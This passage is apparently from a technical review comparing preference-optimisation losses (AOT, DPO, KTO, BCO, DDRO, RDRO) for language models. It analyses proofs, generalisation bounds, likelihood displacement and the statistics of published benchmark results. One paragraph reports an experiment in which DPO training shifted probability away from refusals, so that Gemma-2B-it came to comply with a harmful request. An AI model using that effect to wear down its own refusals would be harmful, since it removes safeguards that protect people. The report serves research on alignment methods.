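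KTO is also easier to use when the numbers of chosen and rejected responses differ. AOT's published code needs equally long lists of each to sort, whereas KTO takes any mixture and raises the weight of the rarer label. When Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the chosen responses for a Llama-7B model, KTO still did better than DPO did with all the pairs. In another test, they kept only one response per prompt from the OpenAssistant dataset, which cut the training data by 72%. Mistral-7B trained with KTO on this data won 63.1% of comparisons with the dataset's own answers, against 60.0% when trained with DPO on the full pairs. The error margins overlap, so KTO at least roughly matched DPO. Neither test separated the chosen and rejected responses by type of prompt, so these results do not contradict the failure on FLAN.

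### Training a classifier

Jung and colleagues' method, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), treats the log-ratio as the output of a classifier that has to tell chosen responses from rejected ones:

$$-\log \sigma(\beta u - \delta) \;\text{ for a chosen response}, \qquad -\,w(x)\log \sigma(\delta - \beta v) \;\text{ for a rejected one.}$$

The threshold $\delta$ is halfway between the average chosen and the average rejected value of the log-ratio times $\beta$. Jung and colleagues proved that, without the weights $w(x)$, this loss is always higher than the DPO loss on the same pairs. For any numbers $a$ and $b$,

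$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b}) = 1 + e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-a} + e^{-b} > 1 + e^{-(a+b)}.$$

Taking logarithms, with $a = \beta u - \delta$ and $b = \delta - \beta v$, gives the result.

The proof does not assume that $u$ and $v$ belong to the same prompt, so the bound holds for every way of matching the two lists, including the sorted one. A low BCO loss therefore guarantees a low unpaired AOT loss, even on unpaired data. The reverse does not hold, because BCO pushes every chosen log-ratio above one threshold and every rejected log-ratio below it, whereas two distributions can overlap heavily and still satisfy dominance. On the earlier three-pair batch, with $\beta = 1$, the BCO loss is 1.137 and the unpaired AOT loss is only 0.101.

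The weight $w(x)$ corrects for mismatched prompts by dividing the probability of a prompt in the chosen pool by its probability in the rejected pool. BCO estimates this ratio with a small text-embedding model and logistic regression. In the writing and coding example, a rejected writing answer gets a weight of 6 and a rejected coding answer about 0.29, which raises the share of writing in the rejected pool to 75%, the same as in the chosen pool. The correction assumes that the pools differ only in their prompts. It also works largely by ignoring data. If no coding prompt appears in the chosen pool, for example, the model learns nothing from the rejected code because its weight is zero.

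StableLM-2-1.6B, trained with the plain classifier loss on UltraFeedback labels for GPT-3.5's answers, won 12.2% of comparisons with those answers. Adding the threshold raised the win rate to 13.8%, and adding the weights as well raised it to 16.2%.

AOT could also use these weights. Each rejected log-ratio would occupy a step of the quantile function with width equal to its weight, and sorting would still give the optimal matching. This would keep the rejected quantiles from reflecting a different mixture of prompts, but it would not restore the missing $\log Z$ term.

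### Estimating a density ratio

Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (DDRO), instead train the policy to match $p^+(y \mid x)$, the distribution of responses that a judge would label as good. They argue that DPO and KTO assume particular models of human preference, so more data need not bring the policy closer to what people prefer. DDRO makes no such assumption and is statistically consistent, meaning the policy approaches $p^+$ as the dataset grows.

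It does need an assumption about the data. The reference policy's responses must be a mixture of good and bad ones,

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} = \alpha\, p^+ + (1-\alpha)\, p^-,$$

with the same share $\alpha$ of good responses for every prompt. This amounts to assuming the $\log Z$ problem away. By Bayes' rule, $p^+(y \mid x)$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ times the probability that $y$ gets a good label, divided by the share of good responses for the prompt. That is the formula for the optimal policy in reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the share of good responses in the place of $Z(x)$. A constant share means a constant $\log Z$. If the reference succeeds on 90% of writing prompts and 30% of coding prompts, the assumption is wrong, and $\log Z$ differs by 1.1 between the two.

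DDRO was also unstable in its original form. It estimates the ratio $p^-/p^+$, which has no upper limit. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the loss on a rejected response becomes infinite when the policy makes that response twice as likely as the reference does. That is a small change for a text of several hundred tokens. Higuchi and Suzuki saw spikes in the gradient and flattened the loss to suppress them.

Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (RDRO), note that the flattened loss no longer has the consistency guarantee. Their method, released in April 2026, estimates $p^+/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead. Under the mixture assumption this ratio cannot exceed $1/\alpha$. The loss is

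$$(1+\alpha)\log(1+e^{u}) - u \;\text{ for a chosen response}, \qquad (1-\alpha)\log(1+e^{v}) \;\text{ for a rejected one.}$$

The push on a chosen response stops once its log-ratio reaches $\log(1/\alpha)$ (0.69 for $\alpha = 0.5$) and reverses beyond that. AOT's logistic loss has no such stopping point.

Takahashi and colleagues proved that the policy's error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples if the model is flexible enough to represent $p^+$ and both pools have the same distribution of prompts. Their bound avoids a factor in DDRO's bound that grows as the least likely good response becomes rarer. If that response has a log-probability of −200, the factor is about $e^{400}$. But both guarantees measure error as the squared difference between two probabilities, which is tiny for any long text, even if the policy never produces it. They are therefore weak evidence of how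 well a real model will behave after training on a real dataset.

Takahashi and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 15,700 UltraFeedback responses. Each prompt had either a good or a bad response, but not both. On AlpacaEval, corrected for length, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 17.3 with RDRO, 15.7 with DDRO and 9.3 with KTO. The differences were smaller for the other models. On a second dataset, where every prompt had both a good and a bad response, the three methods mostly had similar scores, but KTO again scored lowest on the largest model.

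KTO may have been at a disadvantage because all the runs used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, a tenth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for it. The mixture assumption also cannot have held exactly, since UltraFeedback is older than the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models in the experiment and its responses did not come from them. Takahashi and colleagues concede that the share of good responses probably varies between prompts, but RDRO's scores changed little when they varied $\alpha$.

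The second dataset also allowed a comparison between RDRO and DPO, which could use the pairs. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, DPO scored 12.4 and RDRO scored 8.8. On the Llama model of the same size, DPO scored 10.1 and RDRO scored 12.7. How much a method loses by ignoring the pairs seems to depend heavily on the model.

### AOT and KTO on HelpSteer and BeaverTails

The direct evidence on AOT with unpaired data comes from Melnyk and colleagues, who trained Merlinite-7B on their two datasets with AOT and with KTO. The classifier and density-ratio experiments did not include AOT.

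| Benchmark | Before training | HelpSteer, AOT | HelpSteer, KTO | BeaverTails, AOT | BeaverTails, KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 81.6 | 82.0 | 81.9 | 82.0 | 82.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 63.2 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 64.1 | 63.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.6 | 62.9 | 62.7 | 63.0 | 62.9 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding falsehoods) | 42.0 | 45.6 | 45.0 | 56.3 | 43.5 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 73.9 | 74.9 | 74.2 | 74.6 | 74.5 |
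| GSM8K (mathematics) | 45.2 | 48.0 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 50.4 |

Melnyk and colleagues conclude that AOT does better than KTO overall. On HelpSteer, the two methods are never more than 0.7 points apart, which is less than the largest difference between hard and soft sorting on the same model. KTO leads on GSM8K with both datasets, but only by 0.5 and 0.7 points.

The exception is TruthfulQA after training on BeaverTails, where AOT scores 56.3 and KTO scores 43.5. A gap of 12.8 points is unlikely to be noise, even without repeated runs, but its cause is unclear. KTO was not simply undertrained, because it raised the GSM8K score by more than AOT did. BeaverTails is about safety, and a model that has become more cautious could avoid more falsehoods without knowing more. Requests for harmful content may also be more common in the rejected pool. If so, AOT could have lowered the probability of any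 response to such requests, which is the shortcut that mismatched prompts allow. Counting chosen and rejected labels by type of prompt, and refusals before and after training, would help identify the cause.

These results also leave out AlpacaEval, the benchmark on which unpaired AOT gained most when trained on paired data. All six benchmarks in the table have fixed answers, so they do not show whether people or a language-model judge would prefer AOT's responses to KTO's after training on unpaired data.

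## What does a low loss guarantee about the trained model?

A low AOT loss on the training data means that the chosen log-ratios lie above the rejected ones at most ranks. Developers also want the same dominance on responses outside the training data, and they want the model to generate better text. Melnyk and colleagues proved a theorem about dominance on new responses, but none of their theorems covers the text that the model generates.

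### The sample-complexity theorem

Let $\varepsilon(\theta)$ be a policy's AOT loss on the whole population that the training data come from. Let $\theta^\star$ be the parameters with the lowest population loss, and $\hat\theta_n$ those with the lowest loss on a sample of $n$ chosen and $n$ rejected responses. The analysis makes four assumptions:

1. The penalty $h$ is convex, never exceeds some maximum $R$, and has a limited slope.
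2. Every log-ratio lies between $-M$ and $M$.
3. The parameters lie in a ball of finite radius, and a small change in them changes each log-ratio by at most a fixed multiple of that change.
4. Some available policy achieves dominance.

The theorem for unpaired data (Theorem 2) then has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\,\varepsilon(\hat\theta_n) \;\le\; \varepsilon(\theta^\star) + A_n + B_n.$$

Here $A_n$ bounds the sampling error for the single policy $\theta^\star$, and $B_n$ bounds the largest sampling error over all policies. Both are sums of Rademacher complexities, which measure how closely some function in a class can match a random sequence of pluses and minuses. A class that can match any such sequence can also fit the noise in a training set.

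The proof has three steps:

- The trained policy's population loss exceeds its sample loss by at most $B_n$. This step needs a bound that covers every policy, because the data determined which policy training produced.
- The trained policy's sample loss is no higher than that of $\theta^\star$, because training found the lowest one.
- The sample loss of $\theta^\star$ exceeds its population loss by at most $A_n$.

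The proof uses the dual form of the loss because it involves plain averages, to which the usual tools for bounding sampling error apply. The dual functions take a single number as input and have bounded slopes, so their class is small enough for $A_n$ to shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Corollary 1 shows that, under the first three assumptions, the gap between $\varepsilon(\hat\theta_n)$ and $\varepsilon(\theta^\star)$ shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the bound takes four times as much data. It also shows that if the fourth assumption holds too and $h$ is the squared hinge without a gap, the expected violation shrinks to zero at that rate. Theorem 3 gives the same rate for paired data. In that setting the reference margins stay fixed, and only the policy's margins need a bound that holds for every policy. In lecture slides on the work of Melnyk and colleagues, Mroueh presents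 the result as showing that the trained model generalises to unseen samples at this rate.

### Why the bound is empty at this scale

The corollary hides its constants, and one of them is the number of trained parameters, $d$. In the proof, $B_n$ contains a term that grows like

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

With 7 billion parameters and the roughly 60,000 training pairs in UltraFeedback, this factor is about 340. It multiplies $R$, the largest possible loss, so the theorem's upper bound is hundreds of times higher than the loss can ever be. Reducing the factor to 0.1 would require 700 billion examples.

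Melnyk and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the model's 7 billion parameters and trains small matrices added to it. If these matrices contained 40 million parameters, the factor would be about 26, which is still far too large. $R$ is also large. If log-ratios can range from −1000 to 1000, the logistic penalty at $\beta = 0.01$ can reach 20, compared with a loss of 0.693 for an untrained policy.

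Generalisation bounds that count parameters are usually too loose to be informative for large neural networks, including those that do well on new data. A loose bound therefore doesn't mean that the model generalises badly, but evidence that it generalises well has to come from held-out tests.

The conclusion about zero violation is also weak because the untrained reference policy already has exactly zero violation, without any data. Nor does that conclusion cover the logistic penalty used in the main experiments. Since $n$ is the number of training examples, neither conclusion explains the gain from larger batches.

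### Gradients from finite batches

Theorem 4 shows that the bias in the gradient disappears as batches grow. Besides the conditions described earlier, it requires a penalty whose slope has no jumps. The logistic and squared hinge penalties meet this requirement, but the plain hinge does not.

The proof compares each response's partner in the batch with the partner it would have if the program could sort the whole population. The typical distance between these two partners equals the distance between matching ranks in two independent samples from one distribution, which shrinks to zero as the samples grow.

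If log-ratios are spread evenly over some range, for example, the root-mean-square value of this distance for a batch of $n$ is $1/\sqrt{3(n+1)}$ of that range. That is 19% for a batch of 8 and 10% for a batch of 35, the largest that Melnyk and colleagues could fit on a GPU. These figures bound the error in a single gradient. The bias is smaller because some of the errors cancel on average.

### Testing dominance on held-out responses

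Testing a finished model is much easier than predicting how training will turn out. The held-out data played no part in choosing the policy, so the number of parameters doesn't affect the error bound. With 2,000 held-out chosen responses, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality implies with 95% confidence that, for all thresholds at once, the measured share of log-ratios below the threshold is within about 3 percentage points of the true share. The same holds for the rejected responses.

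Melnyk and colleagues plotted quantiles on a paired test set for models trained with DPO, KTO and both versions of AOT. One plot shows the log-ratios of chosen and rejected responses at each percentile. The other shows the margins of the trained models and of Merlinite-7B, the base model for the fine-tuning. The researchers report that AOT produced dominance in both plots, and a wider gap between chosen and rejected log-ratios than DPO or KTO did.

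This is direct evidence that dominance can carry over to new responses, but weaker evidence that AOT is better at producing it. A wider gap may only mean that the policy has moved further from the reference, because doubling every log-ratio would double the gap without changing the order of any two responses. The margin plot's logarithmic axis, which runs from −1000 to 1000, also makes differences in the tails hard to see. The researchers reported error bars only for AlpacaEval.

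A bootstrap would add the missing uncertainty. It repeatedly draws prompts from the test set with replacement and recalculates the violation each time:

```
for each held-out prompt i
    u[i] = log-ratio of the chosen response
    v[i] = log-ratio of the rejected response

repeat 2,000 times
    draw as many prompts as there are, with replacement,
        keeping each prompt's two responses together
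    sort the drawn u;  sort the drawn v
    d = sorted u − sorted v
    record (sum of d² over ranks with d < 0) / (sum of all d²)

report the 95th percentile of the recorded values
```

The recorded value is del Barrio and colleagues' index of almost stochastic dominance. It does not change when all log-ratios double, so it compares methods more fairly than the raw gap does. Drawing whole prompts matters because the two responses to a prompt tend to have related log-ratios. For paired AOT, the policy's margins replace $u$ and the reference margins replace $v$.

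If the reported value is below a threshold set in advance, such as 0.01, the test supports near-dominance. A small sample can easily miss a violation, so finding none in the sample is not enough. The test cannot assess the extreme tails, because the lowest 1% of 2,000 responses is only 20, and no resample can contain a value below the lowest one observed. A comparison between AOT and DPO should also include several training runs of each, since resampling prompts does not capture the variation between runs.

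### Dominance while every response becomes less likely

As the comparison with KTO showed, the unpaired AOT loss does not change if every log-ratio falls by the same amount. If we subtract 50 from all six log-ratios in the earlier three-pair batch, the loss stays at 0.101, but every response, chosen or rejected, becomes about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times less likely. Dominance can even improve while the chosen responses lose probability, as long as the rejected ones lose more.

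DPO also leaves the overall level of the log-probabilities undetermined. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this likelihood underdetermination and points out that once the gap within a pair is wide, the loss gives almost no incentive to raise either probability again. Under DPO and paired AOT, the log-probabilities of both responses can shift together by a different amount for each prompt without changing the loss. Unpaired AOT is slightly more restrictive because the shift must be the same for all prompts, but it doesn't fix the overall level either.

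The held-out plot suggests that this happened in practice. The marks on its log-ratio axis run from 0 down to −1000, so most chosen responses appear to have lost probability under all four methods. The axis alone does not prove this, because the marks are 200 apart and some values could be positive. The plot may also show raw log-probabilities labelled as rewards. These would produce a similar axis, since they are never positive and often reach several hundred below zero for long responses. The average chosen log-ratio on the test set would settle the question.

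### Why chosen responses lose probability

In DPO-type training, the probability of chosen responses often falls, an effect researchers often call likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared the distributions of log-probabilities before and after DPO. Both chosen and rejected responses were initially concentrated at high values, and the share in that range dropped sharply for both after training.

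A low loss does not guarantee that the chosen response has a high probability, because the loss sets too few conditions. *C2-DPO* (2025) notes that the loss fixes only one relation between the two unknown probabilities in each pair, and that one solution has both close to zero. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds that driving the rejected response's probability to zero gives the lowest loss, whatever happens to the probability of the chosen one.

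Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derived when a gradient step will lower the chosen probability. Let $g_+$ and $g_-$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. After one small DPO step on a single pair, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\|g_+\|^2 - g_+ \!\cdot g_- \;\text{ (chosen)}, \qquad g_+ \!\cdot g_- - \|g_-\|^2 \;\text{ (rejected)}.$$

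If the two responses are similar, raising the log-probability of one tends to raise that of the other, and $g_+ \cdot g_-$ is large. Suppose that $\|g_+\|^2 = 1$, $\|g_-\|^2 = 5$ and $g_+ \cdot g_- = 2$. The chosen log-probability then falls by 1 unit and the rejected one by 3, so the gap widens by 2 and the loss decreases. The gap can never shrink in such a step, because it changes by $\|g_+ - g_-\|^2$, which is never negative.

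Sorting does not remove the problem, because AOT still adds the gradients of chosen responses and subtracts those of rejected ones.

Other pairs in the data can also contribute to displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested this with 64 prompts. A training step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and barely affected unrelated text, but it also made responses with a similar meaning more likely. When training combined many pairs, their effects on similar responses interfered. The researchers suggest that this interference may cause displacement.

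*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises a stronger argument that DPO inevitably lowers the chosen probability because the average log-ratio equals a negative KL divergence. That equality holds for responses drawn from the reference policy. Chosen responses are a selected group and often come from other models, so a fall in their probability is likely in many settings but not inevitable.

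### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so any probability the training responses lose goes to other responses. Jian and colleagues studied this using the question "11 × 12 = ?". They drew 500 answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and trained it with DPO on five correct and five incorrect ones. They left out the model's most likely answer, which was not among the preferred ones. The correct answers gained probability and the incorrect ones lost it, as intended, but the most likely answer also gained probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* describes a similar "squeezing effect", in which DPO lowers the probability of every response except the one the model was already most confident in.

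The consequences can be serious when refusals lose probability. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Gemma-2B-it at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. DPO training moved probability away from refusals, and the model could then comply.

A fall in the probability of chosen responses is not always harmful, though. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) hypothesizes that learning a complex preference, such as general instruction-following, can require the policy to spread its probability over more responses. Chosen responses that were among the reference policy's most likely ones would then lose probability as part of successful training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also reports that a higher likelihood does not necessarily come with better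 performance and can come with worse.

UltraFeedback's responses came from models other than Merlinite. If the log-probability of one of them falls from −300 to −600, users will see no difference, because Merlinite would never have produced that response. AOT's loss does not measure which responses have become more likely, and that is the change users will notice.

One remedy is to add a term that rewards a high probability for chosen responses, which Llama's developers did with DPO, according to the survey. AOT could use the same term without changing its sorting. Guo and colleagues instead treat all responses outside the training data as one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. Their loss compares the labelled responses with this hyper response, so lowering the probabilities of all labelled responses together changes the loss.

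### Better log-ratios and better text

Researchers often check a log-ratio reward by measuring its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response has the higher reward. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half, so an untrained policy has an accuracy of 50%. Dominance can hold even when accuracy is low, as in the earlier example with 100 prompts, where accuracy was 1%.

Both measures use a fixed set of responses, while a benchmark such as AlpacaEval scores what the model generates. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) plots DPO loss against win rate (the share of comparisons that a model's responses win) for different policies in a controlled setting. A policy with a lower loss than another can also have a lower win rate. The same can happen with AOT, whose loss also depends only on the responses in the data.

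The data limit what a model can learn from any such loss. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that DPO has no mechanism for raising the probability of an excellent response that the data do not cover, however low the loss gets. Its theorem states that this probability does not change at all, but in a real language model it can change because responses share parameters, as the arithmetic experiment shows. Any gain is a side effect, and a bad response can become more likely in the same way.

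Sun, Li and colleagues (*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, 2025) show how much the choice of responses matters. They trained three models with DPO, using either existing UltraFeedback responses or the model's own responses. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled both sets. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Before training | UltraFeedback responses | Model's own responses |
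|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

With the same loss function, Llama gained three times as much from its own responses, Zephyr gained less than half as much, and Phi-2 got worse. These gaps are as large as many of the gaps between competing losses.

The order of training can also matter. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) measured both the margin that DPO optimises and performance on fixed capability tests. Two training runs that reached the same final $\beta$ by different routes had measurably different test results.

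### Over-optimisation

Continuing to lower the loss can make a model worse. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes earlier findings that performance under DPO and related methods commonly rises and then falls as the policy's KL divergence from the reference grows. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, note that the decline is steeper for methods that train on a fixed dataset than for methods that keep sampling from the current policy.

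Their explanation starts from an approximation to the loss when the log-ratio difference $x$ is small. For the logistic penalty,

$$\log(1+e^{-\beta x}) \;\approx\; \log 2 - \frac{\beta x}{2} + \frac{\beta^2 x^2}{8}.$$

The middle term pushes chosen and rejected responses apart, and the squared term limits how far apart they get. If the responses come from the current policy, the squared term acts like a KL penalty. With a fixed dataset, it does so only while the policy stays close to the reference. In a toy problem with four possible actions, Nguyen and colleagues found that as $\beta$ fell, the gradient of the squared term soon stopped matching that of the KL divergence and could point the opposite way. They correct for this by giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce.

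Sorting weakens this restraint further because, as with IPO, it makes the squared term as small as possible. Under unpaired AOT, chosen and rejected log-ratios can both spread far from zero without increasing the squared term, as long as the two lists spread in the same way. Unpaired AOT may therefore drift further than DPO at the same $\beta$.

The original experiments show no clear sign of harm from drifting away from the reference model. When Melnyk and colleagues varied $\beta$ up to 0.5, AlpacaEval scores generally fell as $\beta$ rose, so the settings that allowed the most drift did best. But each run lasted only about an hour, and they did not report scores at different stages of training or at measured KL divergences. Plotting AlpacaEval scores against KL divergence for AOT and DPO would show whether AOT's quality peaks at a lower divergence than DPO's.

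## What gains did the original experiments report?

In the spring of 2024, Melnyk and colleagues compared both versions of AOT with DPO, KTO and IPO. They trained the same base models on the same data with each method and had a stronger language model judge the answers on a benchmark. Both versions of AOT scored higher on this benchmark than the other three methods for every base model. The methods differed little on six standard tests.

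### The set-up

The five base models were Merlinite-7B, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, Starling-LM-7B-alpha, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They have 7 to 8 billion parameters and could already follow instructions. All but the Llama model descend from Mistral-7B, so the five are not independent tests. Some had already had preference training, including Starling, which was trained with reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Merlinite, the main base model, had not. According to *Model Card for Merlinite-7B-pt*, its developers built it from Mistral-7B-v0.1, with the larger Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct as the teacher. They also trained a version on AI feedback, Merlinite-7B-pt, which would have been a natural extra baseline, but Melnyk and colleagues did not include it.

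Every method was trained on the more than 60,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, using LoRA and $\beta = 0.01$. Each training run took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs, and testing took another hour. Melnyk and colleagues do not report the learning rate, number of epochs or batch size behind the main results, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to find these in their code.

For the main AlpacaEval results, GPT-4 judged the models' answers to 805 questions. Because GPT-4 was expensive, the researchers used Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge for most experiments. On the six other benchmarks, the models saw no worked examples before each question, which makes the tests harder than usual, so the scores are not comparable with most published ones.

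### Results for Merlinite-7B

The first row gives the AlpacaEval win rate with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Benchmark | Before training | KTO | DPO | IPO | AOT paired | AOT unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 17.1 | 24.9 | 27.4 | 27.7 | 29.9 | 31.3 |
| ARC | 81.6 | 82.7 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| HellaSwag | 63.2 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| MMLU | 62.6 | 63.0 | 63.1 | 63.0 | 62.9 | 62.8 |
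| TruthfulQA | 42.0 | 48.7 | 50.6 | 46.5 | 50.8 | 51.1 |
| Winogrande | 73.9 | 74.9 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 74.4 | 74.4 |
| GSM8K | 45.2 | 53.9 | 52.0 | 52.3 | 53.1 | 51.8 |

DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 10.3 points and unpaired AOT raised it by 14.2, so most of AOT's gain came from preference training in general.

The methods score about the same on the other benchmarks. Averaged over all six, paired AOT scores 65.0, unpaired AOT, DPO and KTO all score 64.8, and IPO scores 63.9, mostly because of TruthfulQA. In their abstract, Melnyk and colleagues call the AOT models state of the art for their size on these benchmarks and on AlpacaEval. In their conclusion, they claim only that the results are competitive, which fits the table better.

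### Sampling error in the GPT-4 scores

With 805 questions, a win rate of 30% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{805}} \approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6 points, if each verdict counts as a win or a loss. The difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 2.3 points if the results are independent. Unpaired AOT's lead over DPO is 3.9 points, or about 31 questions. That is 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about two. Paired AOT's lead of 2.5 points is only 1.1 standard errors. The lead of unpaired AOT over KTO, at 6.4 points, is nearly three.

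These figures are somewhat too cautious because all the models answered the same questions. A hard question tends to be hard for every model, so the difference between two scores varies less than the figures imply. The standard error of that difference depends on how often one model wins and the other loses on the same question. For AOT and DPO, this would happen on about 42% of questions if their results were independent. If it happened on 30%, the standard error would fall to 1.9 points and the lead would be just over two standard errors. Calculating the exact figure would require the verdicts on individual questions, but the published tables contain only totals.

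Sampling error also doesn't include variation between training runs. Melnyk and colleagues say in the NeurIPS version's checklist that repeating the GPT-4 evaluations would have cost too much, so each GPT-4 score comes from one run.

### Four runs of each method

The best evidence for AOT comes from repeated runs with Llama-3-70B as the judge. Melnyk and colleagues trained and tested Merlinite four times with each method, using different random seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the results from those runs, next to the result of the single run from their comparison of the two judges.

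| Method | Mean of four runs | Standard deviation | Single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOT unpaired | 48.1 | 0.35 | 48.4 |
| AOT paired | 46.8 | 1.48 | 44.3 |
| IPO | 45.7 | 1.56 | 43.1 |
| DPO | 39.2 | 2.35 | 36.8 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 1.23 | 35.7 |
| Before training | 28.8 | – | 28.8 |

The standard error of a mean over four runs is half the standard deviation. Unpaired AOT leads DPO by 8.9 points and paired AOT leads it by 7.6, with standard errors of 1.2 and 1.4 from the variation between runs. Both leads are far too large to be explained by differences between random seeds. All the runs used the same 805 questions, so the choice of questions adds a further error of up to about 2.5 points. With both sources of error combined, unpaired AOT's lead over DPO is still more than three standard errors, and paired AOT's is 2.7.

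AOT's leads over IPO are much less certain. Paired AOT is 1.1 points ahead, about one standard error, so the two methods are indistinguishable here. Unpaired AOT's 2.4-point lead has borderline statistical significance even before allowing for the choice of questions. The 1.3-point difference between the two versions of AOT could also be noise.

IPO is a pairwise method that does no sorting, yet it closed 6.5 points of the 8.9-point gap between DPO and unpaired AOT. A large improvement over DPO was therefore possible in this set-up without comparing distributions, and DPO's low score may be due more to these settings than to pairwise training.

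This depends on the judge, however. IPO scored only 0.3 points higher than DPO with GPT-4 as the judge, but 6.3 points higher with Llama-3-70B in the single runs. Melnyk and colleagues point out that the methods rank in the same order under both judges, and they treat Llama as a cheap substitute for GPT-4. That is reasonable for choosing between settings during development, but the sizes of the gaps differ between the judges. AOT's lead over DPO could also be smaller with GPT-4 as the judge, but nobody has scored repeated runs with GPT-4 to measure it.

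Melnyk and colleagues also stress that the unpaired AOT scores vary little, with a standard deviation of 0.35 points, or about three questions. But four runs give only a rough estimate, and the true standard deviation could plausibly be as high as 1.3, close to those for KTO and paired AOT.

### The other base models

The table gives AlpacaEval win rates for all five base models, with Llama-3-70B as the judge. Each score comes from a single run.

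| Base model | Before training | KTO | IPO | DPO | AOT paired | AOT unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlinite-7B | 28.8 | 35.7 | 43.1 | 36.8 | 44.3 | 48.4 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 5.6 | 12.6 | 15.5 | 17.9 | 24.4 | 22.5 |
| Starling-7B | 14.3 | 27.2 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 30.4 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.4 | 28.5 | 33.2 | 33.1 | 33.6 | 35.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 25.6 | 27.4 | 28.4 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 34.3 |

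Unpaired AOT leads DPO by 2.7 to 11.6 points, and by 6.0 on average. Paired AOT leads DPO by 0.5 to 7.5 points, and by 4.1 on average. Both leads are largest on Merlinite, the model used for most of the development work.

Several of the leads are too small to interpret. On Llama-3-8B, paired AOT scores 33.6 and DPO scores 33.1, a difference of four questions. In the repeated Merlinite runs, the single-run scores for paired AOT, IPO and DPO each differed by about 2.5 points from their four-run means. Even the 2.7-point lead of unpaired AOT on Llama could therefore be due to chance.

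The two versions of AOT take the top two places on all five base models. If the five methods were equally good and the base models independent, this would happen about once in 100,000 times. But the base models are not independent, and a setting that favoured AOT on one would probably favour it on the others too. The consistent ranking is therefore stronger evidence against luck than against an uneven comparison.

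Repeating the runs on the other four base models would have been feasible. Three more runs of each method on each model would have meant 60 runs of about two hours each, or about five days on the same machine.

The standard benchmarks again show only small differences on these models. One of the AOT versions has the highest TruthfulQA score on every base model, although unpaired AOT never leads DPO by more than 1.7 points. On GSM8K, the mathematics test, unpaired AOT has the lowest score of the five methods on four of the five base models. It still scores higher than the model before training each time, and trails the best method by at most 2.1 points. Unpaired AOT may therefore trade a little mathematical accuracy for answers that the judge prefers.

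### Why might discarding the pairs help?

Unpaired AOT scores higher than paired AOT on four of the five base models, and its average across all five is 2.0 points higher. This is surprising because unpaired AOT does not use the pairing that UltraFeedback supplies.

The difference may be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, there would still be a 3 in 8 chance that one of them would lead on at least four of five models. The repeated runs on Merlinite do not show a clear difference between them either.

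The amount of re-matching could explain the difference, if it is real. DPO never re-matches responses. Paired AOT may often match a pair with itself, because the order of the margins can be slow to change, whereas unpaired AOT starts re-matching as soon as the log-ratios separate. On the same four base models, scores rise from DPO to paired AOT to unpaired AOT, but on OpenHermes paired AOT does best.

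More re-matching could help by reducing the influence of wrong labels or of differences in response length, the two effects noted in the comparison with DPO. Unpaired AOT may also move the policy further from the reference model, and the settings that allowed more drift had higher AlpacaEval scores in these experiments.

None of these explanations requires dominance itself to be useful. A simple control would help test whether it is. It would use the same logistic loss but match each chosen response with a rejected response drawn at random from the batch. If random matching did as well as sorting, the benefit would come from breaking up the pairs, and comparing quantiles would add nothing. If sorting did better, the case for a distributional loss would be much stronger. Melnyk and colleagues did not run this control.

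### One β for every method

Melnyk and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$ throughout. They chose it after training Merlinite with all five methods at values up to 0.5 and scoring the resulting models on AlpacaEval, with Llama-3-70B as the judge. Scores generally fell as $\beta$ rose. They published the scores as a graph and described only the general trend.

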